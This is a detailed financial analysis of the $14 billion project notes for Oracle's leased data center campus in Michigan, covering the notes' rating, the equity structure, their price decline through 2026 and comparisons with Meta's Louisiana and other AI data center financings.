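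Project ratings can also fall a long way. On October 2, KBRA cut $2.2 billion of bonds for Brightline, a Florida passenger railroad, from CCC+ to C, a rating close to default. Those bonds were investment grade when Brightline sold them in 2024. The comparison is limited because Brightline depended on ticket sales, while the Michigan issuer will collect a fixed rent.

The argument for the rating is that the contracts leave noteholders with little construction risk. Oracle can't terminate for late delivery, and the equipment is on order. A large contingency, a guaranty and more than $2 billion of equity would absorb losses before the noteholders, who also have the campus as collateral. KBRA also doesn't give high ratings to every data center with a good lease. It gave A+, four notches higher, to loans of QTS, a data center company, that are backed by a pool of properties leased to investment-grade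 technology companies, even though most of that debt is interest-only and will need refinancing.

The defense of the BBB rating is convincing on construction risk alone. While Oracle is healthy, noteholders would lose money only if there were a very large cost overrun, or a long delay combined with a dispute over rent. The rating is weaker where it depends on Oracle. BBB was reasonable in May, when the three largest agencies all rated Oracle at that level. Since S&P's downgrade, the rating has been justified only if S&P is too harsh on Oracle or if the campus merits a notch above Oracle's rating, which is hard to argue while the campus is unfinished.

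## The equity from Blackstone and Related Digital

The BBB rating applies only to the notes. The sponsors are paid last, so they take the first losses. But if Oracle pays its rent until 2045, that rent will have repaid $14 billion of borrowing, and the sponsors will own the campus free of debt.

### Who holds the stake

Blackstone-affiliated funds put in about $2 billion, according to Barbuscia and colleagues. Related Digital's share is undisclosed, but the term sheet implies total equity of at least $2.3 billion, the figure used in the examples below.

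The parties have not named the Blackstone funds that hold the equity. In Related Digital's April release, Nadeem Meghji, who runs Blackstone's real estate business, spoke for the investment, so Blackstone's real estate funds are the most likely holders. Other Blackstone funds may also have invested. When Blackstone agreed in June to sell its stake in three Virginia data centers, the sellers came from its real estate, infrastructure and Tactical Opportunities businesses, according to Simpson Thacher's *Blackstone to Sell Interest in Three Northern Virginia Data Centers* (2026).

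Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust (BREIT), a $57 billion property fund, reports publicly on its investments. BREIT's *Q2 2026 Stockholder Letter* (2026) presents its 35.4% stake in the data center company QTS as its route into the sector. BREIT is therefore probably not the main holder of Blackstone's stake in the Saline Township project, though a stockholder letter is not a full list of investments. Blackstone's private funds publish much less. If one of them holds the stake, it will probably sell long before 2045, because such funds usually last about ten years.

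The joint venture agreement is also private, so outsiders don't know who can force a sale or how the owners divide profits. In a typical property venture, the developer runs the project and the larger investor can veto the budget, a refinancing or a sale. The developer often gets an extra share of profits once both owners have earned a minimum return. It may also charge a fee, which at 3% of $12 billion in construction costs would be $360 million, about as much as Related Digital seems to have invested. But because Related Digital's parent gave a construction guaranty, the Related side could lose more than its equity.

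### How much debt the campus carries

The $14 billion of notes cover 87.5% of the campus's $16 billion cost. If the campus were worth 12.5% less than it cost, the notes would equal its whole value and the equity would be worth nothing on paper. With the term sheet's total of $16.3 billion, the value would have to fall 14%. BREIT reports leverage of 44% across its properties, so their value could fall by more than half before its investors lost everything.

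If the campus fell in value, the owners could keep it and continue collecting the surplus rent as long as the issuer paid the noteholders, unless the indenture requires a minimum value. They would lose money if they had to sell, or if Oracle stopped paying.

The campus's cost is also a poor measure of its value. Part of the $16 billion pays interest during construction, which adds nothing a buyer could use. The campus might sell for well under $16 billion if it opened empty, but it could sell for more with a long Oracle lease.

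### Why lenders accepted so little equity

Lenders can work out how much to lend from the rent instead of the building's price. If the issuer repays the debt in equal installments, the calculation is:

debt = (annual rent ÷ DSCR) × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

With rent of $1.96 billion, coverage of 1.14, an interest rate r of 7.5% and n = 13 yearly payments, the formula gives about $14 billion of debt. If lenders had required coverage of 1.40, the same rent would have supported $11.4 billion, and the owners would have needed another $2.6 billion. If Blackstone had put in the $4 billion it once considered and the notes had shrunk to $12 billion, coverage would have been about 1.33.

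Lenders can tolerate low coverage because Oracle's guaranteed rent can repay the notes before the lease ends. They need the data center's resale value only if Oracle defaults.

If the Michigan data center had no lease, lenders would have no rent to put into the formula. Interest alone would be $1.05 billion a year, so two empty years would cost the owners almost as much as they had invested. They might well walk away and leave the lenders to find a tenant. Lenders therefore often limit loans on unleased buildings to between 50% and 65% of cost. With a 60% limit, the owners would have had to provide $6.4 billion.

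Blackstone avoids that risk at QTS too. BREIT's *2025 Year-End Shareholder Letter* describes QTS as building only after a tenant has signed a lease, usually for 15 to 20 years with scheduled rent increases.

### What the owners earn if they keep the campus

Once the issuer is repaying principal, about $240 million a year would be left for the owners before tax and fees. That is 12% of $2 billion, or a little over 10% of the full $2.3 billion.

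The owners get their principal back only if the campus is still worth something in 2045 or they sell it earlier, whereas a bond that pays 10% also returns the investor's principal at maturity. They also wait about two years for full rent to begin. If they collected $240 million a year for 17 years and the campus then proved worthless, they would earn 5.7% a year, less than the noteholders' 7.65%, despite taking more risk. The campus would have to be worth about $1.5 billion in 2045 for the owners to match the noteholders' return.

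The surplus could be much larger before principal payments begin. If rent were $1.96 billion from the start and the issuer owed only interest, $910 million a year would be left. The table compares annual returns on $2.3 billion invested in spring 2026, assuming the first full year of rent ends in spring 2029 and the owners can take out all surplus cash.

| Campus value in 2045 | $240 million in all 17 years | $910 million for 4 years, then $240 million for 13 |
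|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| $4 billion | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| $8 billion | 12.0% | 19.6% |
| $16 billion | 14.7% | 21.3% |

In the middle column, whether this is a good investment depends on the campus's final value. That value matters much less in the right-hand column, because the owners recover their money within about three years of full rent. The middle column fits KBRA's average coverage better.

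### What the campus might be worth in 2045

A buyer who wanted yearly income equal to 10% of the purchase price would pay $4 billion for a campus that earned $400 million a year, about a fifth of the assumed Oracle rent. The campus would have to earn $1.6 billion a year to be worth $16 billion. Inflation makes these sums easier to reach, since at 2.5% a year, $8 billion in 2045 would buy what $5 billion buys today.

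The land, the planning permission and the grid connection could hold their value well. The cooling and electrical equipment probably won't, since Oracle has no obvious reason to replace it shortly before leaving. Oracle will own the computers. 赵, in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*, a Chinese report on bonds for a data center leased to CoreWeave, notes that owners have limited flexibility to re-let facilities built for AI computing. An owner without debt could at least accept a low rent, which the issuer could not do while it owed noteholders more than $1 billion a year.

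The value of the equity also depends on Oracle's rights at the end of the leases. An option to renew at a low rent, or to buy the campus at a fixed price, would give Oracle much of the value the owners hope to keep. Repayment of the notes doesn't depend on renewal, so KBRA had little reason to describe such options in its summary.

### Selling or refinancing sooner

Buyers compare leased buildings by capitalization rate, or cap rate, which is a year's income after operating costs as a percentage of the price. At a cap rate of 7%, a building earning $7 million a year sells for $100 million. For the same income, a higher cap rate means a lower price.

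Two recent deals give a sense of the market for data center stakes. In November, a Blackstone trust agreed to buy 75% of two ventures that own 13 Amazon data centers, at a cap rate of 7.0% (Rojas 2026, *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion*). Amazon will rent them back for up to 32 years under triple-net leases (Pascus 2026, *Blackstone, Amazon Web Services Sign $5B Data Center Deal*). Blackstone's sale of stakes in three Northern Virginia data centers valued them at $7.8 billion, at a cap rate above 6.5% (Walter-Warner 2026, *Blackstone scores $3.5B in sale of NoVa data center stakes*).

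The estimated Michigan rent of $1.7 billion to $2 billion a year looks reasonable given the Virginia price. The rent works out to $1.75 million to $2.05 million per megawatt of computing capacity, and the Virginia price implies annual income of at least $1.76 million per megawatt.

A buyer would want a higher cap rate in Michigan because Oracle's credit is much weaker than Amazon's and its lease is shorter. The next table assumes a sale in spring 2029, rent of $1.7 billion and repayment of the notes at face value. The return includes $650 million of surplus rent from the year before the sale.

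| Cap rate | Price of the campus | Left after repaying the notes | Owners' annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $24.3 billion | $10.3 billion | 68% |
| 9% | $18.9 billion | $4.9 billion | 34% |
| 11% | $15.5 billion | $1.5 billion | −3% |

Because the owners invested so little, a price drop of about 18%, from $18.9 billion to $15.5 billion, turns an excellent return into a small loss. The first row is unrealistic for now because the notes yielded 7.65% at issue, and a buyer of the campus would take more risk than a noteholder.

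Even the $18.9 billion price in the 9% row depends on an optimistic buyer. If the rent stayed flat, a buyer who paid that price would earn 9% a year only if the campus were worth $18.9 billion when the lease ended. The remaining 16 years of rent, discounted at 9%, are worth about $14.1 billion, barely more than the notes. Nearly all of the owners' profit from a sale would therefore depend on the buyer's confidence in rent increases or in the campus's value after Oracle's lease.

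It may also be hard to find a buyer with enough cash. In the much smaller Virginia deal, Blackstone is taking $2.3 billion of its $3.5 billion in the buyer's shares. The trust buying the Amazon buildings looks like a natural buyer for at least part of the campus, since Blackstone says the trust is looking for new, income-producing data centers leased to investment-grade cloud companies. Oracle qualifies for now, though a one-notch downgrade by S&P would put that in doubt. Blackstone would be on both sides of the sale, so the trust's shareholders would have reason to question the price.

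Refinancing could return the owners' money without a sale. If similar debt yields 6% in spring 2030, 15 years of rent at $1.96 billion a year remain, and lenders still accept coverage of 1.14, the issuer could borrow $16.7 billion. Repaying the notes at $103 per $100 of face value would take $14.4 billion, leaving $2.3 billion, which equals the owners' entire investment. At a yield of 9%, the issuer could borrow only $13.9 billion, too little to repay the notes. If the issuer had to pay a make-whole price, the refinancing would not work even at 6%.

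### Confidence in the lease, or a one-sided bargain?

On a favorable reading, the equity can be thin because Oracle's lease protects the noteholders as a large equity investment would in a riskier project. More equity would have made the notes safer, but it would have lowered the owners' rate of return by spreading the same surplus rent over a larger investment. PIMCO had enough bargaining power to get the maturity it wanted, and it accepted the structure in return for a higher yield than on Oracle's own debt.

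The owners can lose about $2.3 billion, plus whatever Related owes under its guaranty, while the noteholders have $14 billion at risk. But if the campus gains $8 billion in value, the owners keep the entire gain.

The imbalance would be greatest if Oracle failed after several years of large payouts to the owners. If it went bankrupt in spring 2032, before the issuer had repaid any principal, and the noteholders recovered $7 billion from the campus and $1.5 billion from Oracle, they would lose $5.5 billion of principal. Owners who had collected $910 million a year for four years would have received $3.6 billion, for a profit of $1.3 billion. At $240 million a year, they would have lost about $1.3 billion.

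Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized debt-heavy data center deals in a June letter to Blackstone's chief executive, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked who controls the firm's data center companies and what the firm does when one goes bankrupt. The letter, which does not mention Saline Township, cites research that debt-funded buyouts make a company ten times more likely to go bankrupt. That research applies poorly to the Michigan project, because a typical buyout adds debt to a business whose sales can fall, whereas the issuer has a fixed lease and almost no operating costs. Warren's questions about control are more relevant, because the owners decide whether to put in more money if the project runs into trouble.

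The favorable reading better explains why investors bought the notes, since the rent alone can repay them. Whether the deal is fair to noteholders depends largely on when the indenture lets the owners take cash out. Project lenders often block payments to owners when coverage falls below a set level, commonly between 1.1 and 1.2. Coverage here averages only 1.14, so a test at 1.2 could block payments for much of the notes' life, and the owners probably negotiated a lower one. A requirement to hold back surplus cash during the interest-only years would protect noteholders more.

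## How the notes have traded since April 2026

A buyer who paid $98.75 for $100 of the notes in April could have sold them for about $88 six months later. No missed payment has been reported.

| Date in 2026 | Price per $100 | Yield | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | $98.75 | 7.65% | Bloomberg, from unnamed people and its own data |
| After the sale | About $100 | 7.5% | Advisor Perspectives, from Bloomberg data |
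| Late July | About $95 | 8.1% | Advisor Perspectives, from Bloomberg data |
| Late October | About $88 | 9.1% | 杨, from Trace |

Trace is the system to which US dealers report bond trades. Its October figure is the latest published price.

The yields assume the level repayment schedule, with six interest-only years and then 13 equal yearly payments. The yield y is the rate that makes the discounted payments add up to the price:

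price = sum of payment in year t ÷ (1 + y)ᵗ, for t = 1 to 19

The actual repayment schedule is not public, but it makes little difference to the yield. At $88, the notes would yield about 8.8% if the issuer repaid all the principal in 2045, and about 9.2% if it started level repayments in 2028.

A buyer at the official price had also earned about $3.75 of interest by late October. Including that, the loss was about 7%.

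### Why long notes fall so far

The coupon is fixed at $7.50 a year, so when investors want a higher return, the price has to fall enough to provide it. The longer a buyer will be receiving that coupon, the bigger the discount has to be.

If investors start to demand 9% on debt that pays 7.5%, a one-year note falls from $100 to $98.60 and a five-year note to $94.20. The Michigan notes fall further, to $88.60, because their principal stays outstanding for an average of 14 years.

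### Treasury yields and Oracle's credit

The notes' yield rose by about 1.4 percentage points between the sale and late October. The best way to identify the cause is to compare the notes with Oracle's own long-term bonds, whose yields depend on Treasury yields and Oracle's credit but not on whether Walbridge finishes the three data halls.

Oracle's own long-term bonds fell about as much as the notes. Its 2045 bonds yielded 6.98% in early April. By October 10 its 2056 bonds traded at about 82 cents on the dollar and yielded over 8.3%, according to 杨 in *甲骨文CDS利差创历史新高，大摩：巨额资本开支需求集中2028，或引爆债务危机*. That is 1.3 points higher, although the 2056 bonds mature later and probably yielded a little more all along. Allowing for that, changes in Treasury yields and Oracle's credit together explain at least 1 point of the 1.4-point rise in the notes' yield.

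It is hard to separate the effect of Treasury yields on the notes' price from the effect of concerns about AI. The ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.33% around the start of October, its highest since 2002. Higher Treasury yields lower the prices of long-term fixed-rate bonds, including those of companies with no connection to AI.

Investors usually measure Oracle's credit risk by the price of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against default. Five years of protection on $100 million of Oracle debt cost about $1.77 million a year on April 28. On July 17 the price closed at a record $1.98 million, just above the previous peak from March, 赵 reported in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. It reached $2.03 million the following Monday and $2.61 million on October 8.

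The July rise followed S&P's downgrade and the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model that made investors doubt the returns on heavy AI spending. The notes had fallen to about $95 by the end of that month.

If the yield on Oracle's bonds had risen as much as the cost of insuring them against default, Oracle's credit would account for about 0.8 of a point and Treasury yields for about 0.5. But default insurance probably exaggerates the change. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks that made construction loans tied to Oracle had been buying the insurance to hedge those loans. This demand raises its price even if nobody thinks a default has become more likely. About $9.2 billion of Oracle contracts traded in the ten weeks to December 5, 2025, up from $410 million a year earlier.

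Oracle's bond spreads rose less than the cost of insuring its debt. On July 20 its 2056 bonds yielded 263 basis points more than Treasury bonds, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？甲骨文五年期CDS创下历史新高* (2026). If 30-year Treasury bonds yielded about 5.3% in early October, the spread was then about 300 basis points, up 37, while the cost of insurance rose by 58. This suggests that higher Treasury yields and Oracle's weaker credit each lowered the notes' price by roughly four to six cents on the dollar.

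Since then, Oracle's credit has become by far the larger problem. On December 4, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, the insurance cost reached $3.85 million a year and Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Oracle's five-year debt was then yielding more than its 30-year bonds had in October. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day.

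The notes have probably also fallen further, unless Treasury yields have dropped a lot. The price of the insurance rose 1.24 points between October 8 and December 4. If the notes' yield has risen half as much, from 9.1% to about 9.7%, they are worth about $84. At a yield of 10%, they would be worth $82.

### Delays at Oracle's other sites

Part of the worry about Oracle comes from construction delays elsewhere. Its campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, needs a new transmission line, but in August state regulators withdrew their finding that the line's application was complete, and the developer had to start again. According to 杨, Morgan Stanley sees a material risk that the site will have no meaningful power until mid-2028. Oracle had told investors to expect first delivery in the second half of 2027.

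Analysts disagree about whether such delays hurt Oracle's lenders. After Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico, Barclays called the delay neutral for Oracle's credit, reasoning that Oracle can also put off buying chips. Lindsay Tyler, a Morgan Stanley credit analyst, replied that Oracle will still have to buy the chips and that the revenue to pay for them will also arrive later. If the Wisconsin and New Mexico buildings all get power in 2028, Oracle will have to equip them and start paying rent within a few quarters. A $9.4 billion construction loan for the Abilene campus is also due that year.

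Tyler's argument is more convincing for the Michigan notes, because full rent there should begin around 2028, when Oracle may also be paying for several other sites. But Tyler also wrote in July that a downgrade to junk was not imminent, partly because Oracle could sell shares and collect customer prepayments.

### The supply of AI debt

Heavy supply can also push bond prices down, because investors limit how much they hold of one company or industry and, as they near that limit, buy more only at a lower price. In July Oracle already had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index, more than any other nonfinancial company.

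Lotfi Karoui, a credit strategist at PIMCO, recommends comparing a company's dollar bonds with its bonds in other currencies to tell oversupply from a real decline in credit quality (ION Analytics, *PIMCO multi-asset credit strategist on the AI infrastructure buildout versus adoption*). The same company has to repay both, so the risk of default is nearly identical. If only the dollar bonds do badly, the likely reason is oversupply in the dollar market.

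PIMCO's *The AI Split Between US Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* makes that comparison for Amazon and Alphabet, and finds that their euro bonds have done better than their dollar bonds. Oversupply is a sensible explanation, because the large AI spenders make up a bigger share of the dollar market than of the euro market. But few investors doubt that Amazon and Alphabet can pay their debts, so the comparison is less informative about Oracle, where oversupply and doubts about repayment have grown together.

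PIMCO also found six cases over the past year in which a borrower's existing bonds fell unusually far around the announcement of an unexpectedly large or early bond sale, according to 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应* (2026). It found little evidence that AI borrowing was directly pushing up Treasury yields. The part of the notes' fall caused by higher Treasury yields is therefore mostly separate from the AI debt boom, although heavy AI investment could raise interest rates across the economy in the long run.

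Oracle-linked data centers have about $79 billion of construction debt, mostly short-term bank loans that borrowers will have to replace between 2028 and 2032. Many of the replacements will be long-term debt that also depends on Oracle's rent, so they will compete with the Michigan notes for buyers.

### The New Mexico loans

The $18 billion of bank loans for Oracle's New Mexico campus reportedly fell to about 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September. That is a much worse sign than the similar fall in the Michigan notes, because the loans mature sooner.

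If a loan has four years left, someone who buys it at 90 cents on the dollar earns about 3 percentage points a year more than someone who buys it at face value. The price of the Michigan notes fell by a similar amount when their yield rose by 1.4 points. Rising Treasury yields explain little of the fall in the loans' prices, since bank construction loans usually pay a floating rate.

Local problems, including the state land commissioner's objections, partly explain the lower prices. Banks that wanted the loans off their books may also have accepted less than a patient seller would. PIMCO chose not to buy the loans.

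### Has news from Michigan moved the notes?

News about the campus has probably had little effect on the notes' yield. The attorney general filed the appeal over the power contracts a week before the notes priced, so buyers could take it into account, and the project's last detailed update described construction as on schedule. Treasury yields and Oracle's credit account for all but about 0.4 of a percentage point, at most, of the increase in yield, and the general price of data center debt accounts for some of the remainder.

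*Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reported that spreads on notes for data centers Oracle was due to rent jumped on September 24, when investors learned of the force majeure notice at another campus, in New Mexico, then narrowed part of the way back by the end of the day. The notice did not affect construction in Michigan, but it showed that Oracle was willing to look for ways to delay rent, and the Michigan notes depend on rent that starts on a fixed date.

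PIMCO publishes the extra yield on investment-grade bonds backed by data centers over the ordinary bonds of the large cloud companies that rent the facilities. Treasury yields and the tenant's credit affect both kinds of bond and mostly cancel out, so the difference helps isolate the price of data center debt. It was near 180 basis points in late September, around the time of the New Mexico notice, and about 146 on November 10, according to 金融界.

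The Michigan notes look close to that range. In October they yielded about 0.8 percentage points more than Oracle's 2056 bonds, but those bonds have a much longer term. In July, the spread on Oracle's 2036 bonds was 0.58 points narrower than the spread on its 2056 bonds. The notes' premium over an Oracle bond with a term close to their average life was probably 1.2 points or a little more.

### PIMCO's sales

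PIMCO has cut its position by about 50%, according to regulatory filings described in the Bloomberg report that 杨 relayed on October 28. By that account, it sold while prices were relatively high and remained one of the largest holders. Yet Bloomberg reported on July 28 that PIMCO held about $10 billion of the debt across its funds, the same amount it reportedly bought in April.

Both statements are hard to accept as written. US mutual funds' full holdings normally become public about two months after a quarter ends, so filings available in late October would show portfolios from the end of August at the latest. If PIMCO still had $10 billion on July 28, it would have had to sell about $5 billion, more than a third of the whole issue, in roughly five weeks. It would also have sold at about $95 or less, which is below the issue price and not a high point.

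More likely, the July article gave the amount PIMCO originally bought, and many of the sales had already happened in the spring at close to $100. PIMCO was looking for buyers before the notes priced, as GMT8 Press reported on April 9.

The filings may also cover only part of the position. PIMCO manages money for pension funds and other institutions in accounts whose holdings are not public, and it could have sold notes from its mutual funds while keeping those in the accounts. About $5 billion is a reasonable estimate of the remaining position, but the true figure could be higher.

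PIMCO escaped the crash only on the notes it sold, although the headline on 杨's article says it escaped entirely. If PIMCO paid $97.75 and sold $5 billion of notes at $100, it made about $115 million plus interest. On the $5 billion it kept, it had a paper loss of about $490 million at October's price.

PIMCO was also selective about other AI debt. It passed on a large Broadcom and Anthropic financing and on about $11 billion of SoftBank junk bonds, but took $4 billion of a SpaceX deal.

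### Who loses from a lower price, and who from a default

A fall in the notes' price causes losses for holders who sell or who must report what their holdings are worth. A mutual fund values its bonds every day, so an investor who leaves after the notes have fallen gets less money back. A hedge fund that bought the notes with borrowed money may have to give its lender more collateral or sell while the price is low.

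A life insurer that plans to hold the notes until 2045 can mostly ignore their market price. US insurers generally carry investment-grade bonds at close to what they paid for them. If the issuer pays on time, the insurer earns the yield it expected, and anyone who buys at $88 benefits from the lower price.

The campus owners' interest payments don't rise when the notes fall in price. They borrowed at 7.5%, and by October the same debt would have cost them about 9.1%. Whoever borrows next to build a data center for Oracle bears that higher cost. But the owners can't profitably refinance at the higher rate, and a buyer of the campus would probably demand a higher return.

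A default would hurt every noteholder, including the insurer that ignored the price, and the owners would lose the campus. In the earlier example of an Oracle bankruptcy in 2032, with the campus re-let at half the rent, noteholders recovered about 61 cents on the dollar. A noteholder who had paid $98.75 would lose about $38, and one who had paid $88 would lose $27, before counting the interest they had collected.

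### Will the spread narrow?

PIMCO expects the extra spread on data center bonds to keep shrinking. Karoui argues that permit restrictions and higher costs are slowing construction, so developers will sell fewer bonds in the near term. A slower buildout would also keep computing power scarce, which supports rents and occupancy at existing data centers. Karoui expects bonds backed by buildings leased to the largest cloud companies to do better than those companies' ordinary bonds.

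If the extra spread on the Michigan notes fell by 34 basis points, as PIMCO's average did between late September and November 10, the notes would gain about $2.40 from a price of $88. That gain would be small compared with the losses that a decline in Oracle's credit can cause. The extra spread can also narrow while prices are falling, if a tenant's own bonds fall faster than the bonds on its data centers.

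PIMCO also has money at stake in the forecast. But local opposition and power shortages are holding up new sites, which supports its argument, and a finished campus with a grid connection would be worth more if few others were being built.

The argument is weaker for Oracle than for Amazon or Microsoft. According to a summary accompanying Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, a slower buildout should favor "diversified hyperscalers" (cloud companies with other large sources of income) and make things harder for builders with a lot of debt. Such builders still owe interest, rent and chip payments when their revenue is late. Oracle is one of the large cloud companies, but its finances look more like those of the indebted builders. PIMCO welcomes the delays because they reduce the supply of bonds, but the same delays worry Morgan Stanley.

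Arguably, the notes also still pay too little. PIMCO's *What Would the Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending* explains that when a company borrows to make a large and uncertain bet, its shareholders keep the gains if the bet succeeds, but its lenders share the losses if it fails. A noteholder gets the same $7.50 a year whether Oracle becomes the leading provider of AI computing capacity or barely survives. So as Oracle bets more, lenders should demand a higher yield, even if the bet is good on average.

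Whether $88 was low enough depends on how likely Oracle is to default and how much the noteholders would then recover. At that price the notes yielded about 3.75 points more than the ten-year Treasury bond at its October peak. On the usual assumption that Oracle's ordinary creditors would recover 40 cents on the dollar, the October price of insurance against an Oracle default implied a default risk of about 4.4% a year. If the notes defaulted whenever Oracle did, a buyer at $88 would have needed to recover only about 12 cents on the dollar to match the return on Treasury bonds.

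December's insurance price implies a risk of about 6.4% a year, which raises the required recovery to about 37 cents. Insurance prices overstate the true risk because sellers want a profit and banks are eager to hedge, so the notes may well be worth $88 or more to a patient buyer. But if Oracle failed and the campus stayed empty, noteholders would recover only about 11 cents through their claim on Oracle. A buyer at $88 is therefore relying on Oracle to survive or on someone else to want the campus.

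## Other ways AI data centers are financed with debt

The Michigan noteholders need Oracle to keep paying until 2045. Lenders to other AI data centers have accepted different risks, such as a tenant that can leave after four years or a loan that falls due long before the lease ends.

The table compares the Michigan notes with six other financings. A residual value guarantee is a tenant's promise to compensate investors if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves.

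| Site and borrower | Tenant | Size and form | Maturity | Rating | Equity share | Protection when the lease ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan: RD Michigan Property Owner I | Oracle | $14 billion of project bonds | 2045 | BBB | About 14% | Rent from the original leases should already have repaid the debt |
| Louisiana: Beignet Investor | Meta | $27.3 billion of project bonds | 2049 | A+ | Under 10% | Meta's residual value guarantee |
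| El Paso, Texas: Sopaipilla Investor | Meta | $12.55 billion of project bonds | 2048 | A+ and AA- (preliminary) | About 9% | Meta's residual value guarantee |
| Texas and Wisconsin: developers' project companies | Oracle | $38 billion of bank loans | Short-term | Investment grade | About 12% in Texas | The loans fall due first, so lenders depend on refinancing |
| New Mexico: developer's project company | Oracle | $18 billion bank loan | Four years, extendable to six | Investment grade | Not public | The loan falls due first, so lenders depend on refinancing |
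| Nevada: SV RNO Property Owner 1 | Nvidia, according to press reports | $3.8 billion of project bonds | 2031 | Ba1 (junk) | About 11% | The bonds fall due first, so lenders depend on refinancing |
| No single site: Oracle | None | $25 billion of corporate bonds | Several dates | BBB at the time | Not applicable | No lease; Oracle repays from its whole business |

Most of these differences come from the lease. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) argues that the rating of a data center bond is essentially a rating of its lease. The law firm, which worked on both the Michigan and the Louisiana bonds, groups the two deals together because a strong tenant backs each one, so the bond's rating follows the tenant's. Rating agencies assign a lower rating if the builder might not finish or the borrower will have to refinance. They assign a junk rating if the cloud company's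 support is missing, capped or starts only when rent payments begin.

Rating agencies give little or no weight to lease renewals that a tenant can refuse, so Meta's Louisiana lease would have been very hard to borrow against by itself.

### Meta's Louisiana campus

Funds run by Blue Owl, the firm that stayed out of the Michigan deal, own 80% of the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Meta owns the other 20%. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion. In October 2025 Beignet Investor, the company Blue Owl's side used to borrow, sold $27.3 billion of bonds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). PIMCO bought $18 billion, so the two firms together bought over three-quarters of the debt.

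The bonds pay about 6.58% interest and mature in May 2049. (CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* gives the coupon as 6.681%, probably a misprint for 6.581%.) Business Standard reported that the bonds repay all their principal in installments. The Michigan notes appear to do the same.

Meta will start paying rent on June 1, 2029, according to High Yield Harry's finance newsletter *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. The first lease term lasts four years, and Meta can extend the lease four times, for four years each. The last extension would end as the bonds mature. If Meta renews every time, its rent should repay the bonds, but it can leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045.

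The next table estimates how much Beignet would still owe on each of those dates, assuming equal yearly payments that begin with the rent.

| Meta leaves in | Years of rent paid | Bonds outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 4 | $24.2 billion |
| 2037 | 8 | $20.3 billion |
| 2041 | 12 | $15.1 billion |
| 2045 | 16 | $8.5 billion |

To cover these amounts, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. Suppose Meta leaves in 2037, when the campus is worth $12 billion and the guaranteed value is $21 billion. Meta pays the $9 billion difference, and that money plus the sale of the campus repays the $20.3 billion of bonds. If the guaranteed value were only $18 billion, Meta would pay $6 billion and the lenders would be $2.3 billion short. (Both cases assume that Beignet gets the money before Meta receives anything on its own 20% stake.)

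The guarantee therefore works only if it exceeds the outstanding debt on every date when Meta can leave. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan says it does, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation. This is plausible, since Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), citing Fortune, puts Meta's guarantee at $28 billion, slightly more than the bonds. The 16-year limit also leaves no obvious gap, because if Meta renews in 2045, it owes rent until the bonds mature.

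Meta's guarantee was decisive in starting a bidding war among lenders for the debt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

The Michigan deal did not need such a guarantee, because the original leases last long enough to repay the notes and Oracle has few ways to end them early. If Oracle no longer wanted the campus, it would still owe roughly $2 billion a year, whereas Meta could owe over $10 billion at once if it left its own. Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapsed, when its campus would be worth little and the payment would be near its maximum. Lenders can accept this because Meta's credit is far stronger than Oracle's.

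The guarantee could also lead to a dispute. Meta owes the payment only under certain conditions, which it hasn't published, and the amount depends on the value of a giant campus that few companies could use. Meta would gain from a high valuation and the bondholders from a low one. Oracle's rent is fixed, so there is less to dispute.

### Less construction risk and less equity

The Louisiana lenders also bear less construction risk. According to *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23, Meta covers costs above 105% of the budget. If a $27 billion project cost $30 billion, the venture would pay the first $1.35 billion of the overrun and Meta would pay the remaining $1.65 billion. Meta also pays full rent if construction is late and gradually gets the money back through credits. In Michigan, Oracle must also pay rent on late halls, but KBRA mentions no promise by Oracle to cover overruns.

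S&P's analysts considered the Louisiana project itself pretty risky, according to The Information, but Meta's backing raised the bonds' rating to A+, one notch below Meta's own.

Meta's support also let the owners put in very little equity. The borrower raised nearly $30 billion in debt and equity, of which less than 10% was equity. MTS puts the equity share at 22%, but it counts all of Blue Owl's $7 billion cash contribution as equity, and according to Meta's announcement, part of Blue Owl's money came from the bonds.

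The debt service coverage ratio is reportedly about 1.12, almost the same as the Michigan project's. MTS took that figure from someone else's reconstruction of an S&P report, so it is only a rough guide.

### What Meta gets for the extra cost

The Louisiana bonds cost 1.14 percentage points a year more than Meta's own 2053 bonds, according to findvalue23. The blog estimates the extra cost at $6.5 billion over 24 years, without accounting for the gradual repayment of principal. The extra cost is about $5 billion on the level schedule used above.

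In return, Meta can leave if it no longer needs the campus, and it keeps most of the debt off its balance sheet. US accounting rules let a tenant ignore lease renewals until they are "reasonably certain" and a residual value guarantee until a payment is "probable", as IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) explains. Initial terms for data center leases used to last 10 to 15 years, but some now last only four, partly because tenants worry that chips will quickly become obsolete.

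The rating agencies disagree about how to treat such deals. Moody's called the disclosures opaque and said it might add some of the obligations to a tenant's debt. The lease commitments of five large cloud companies, including Meta and Oracle, doubled in a year to $969 billion, and more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting for the Louisiana venture but flagged it as an especially difficult judgment.

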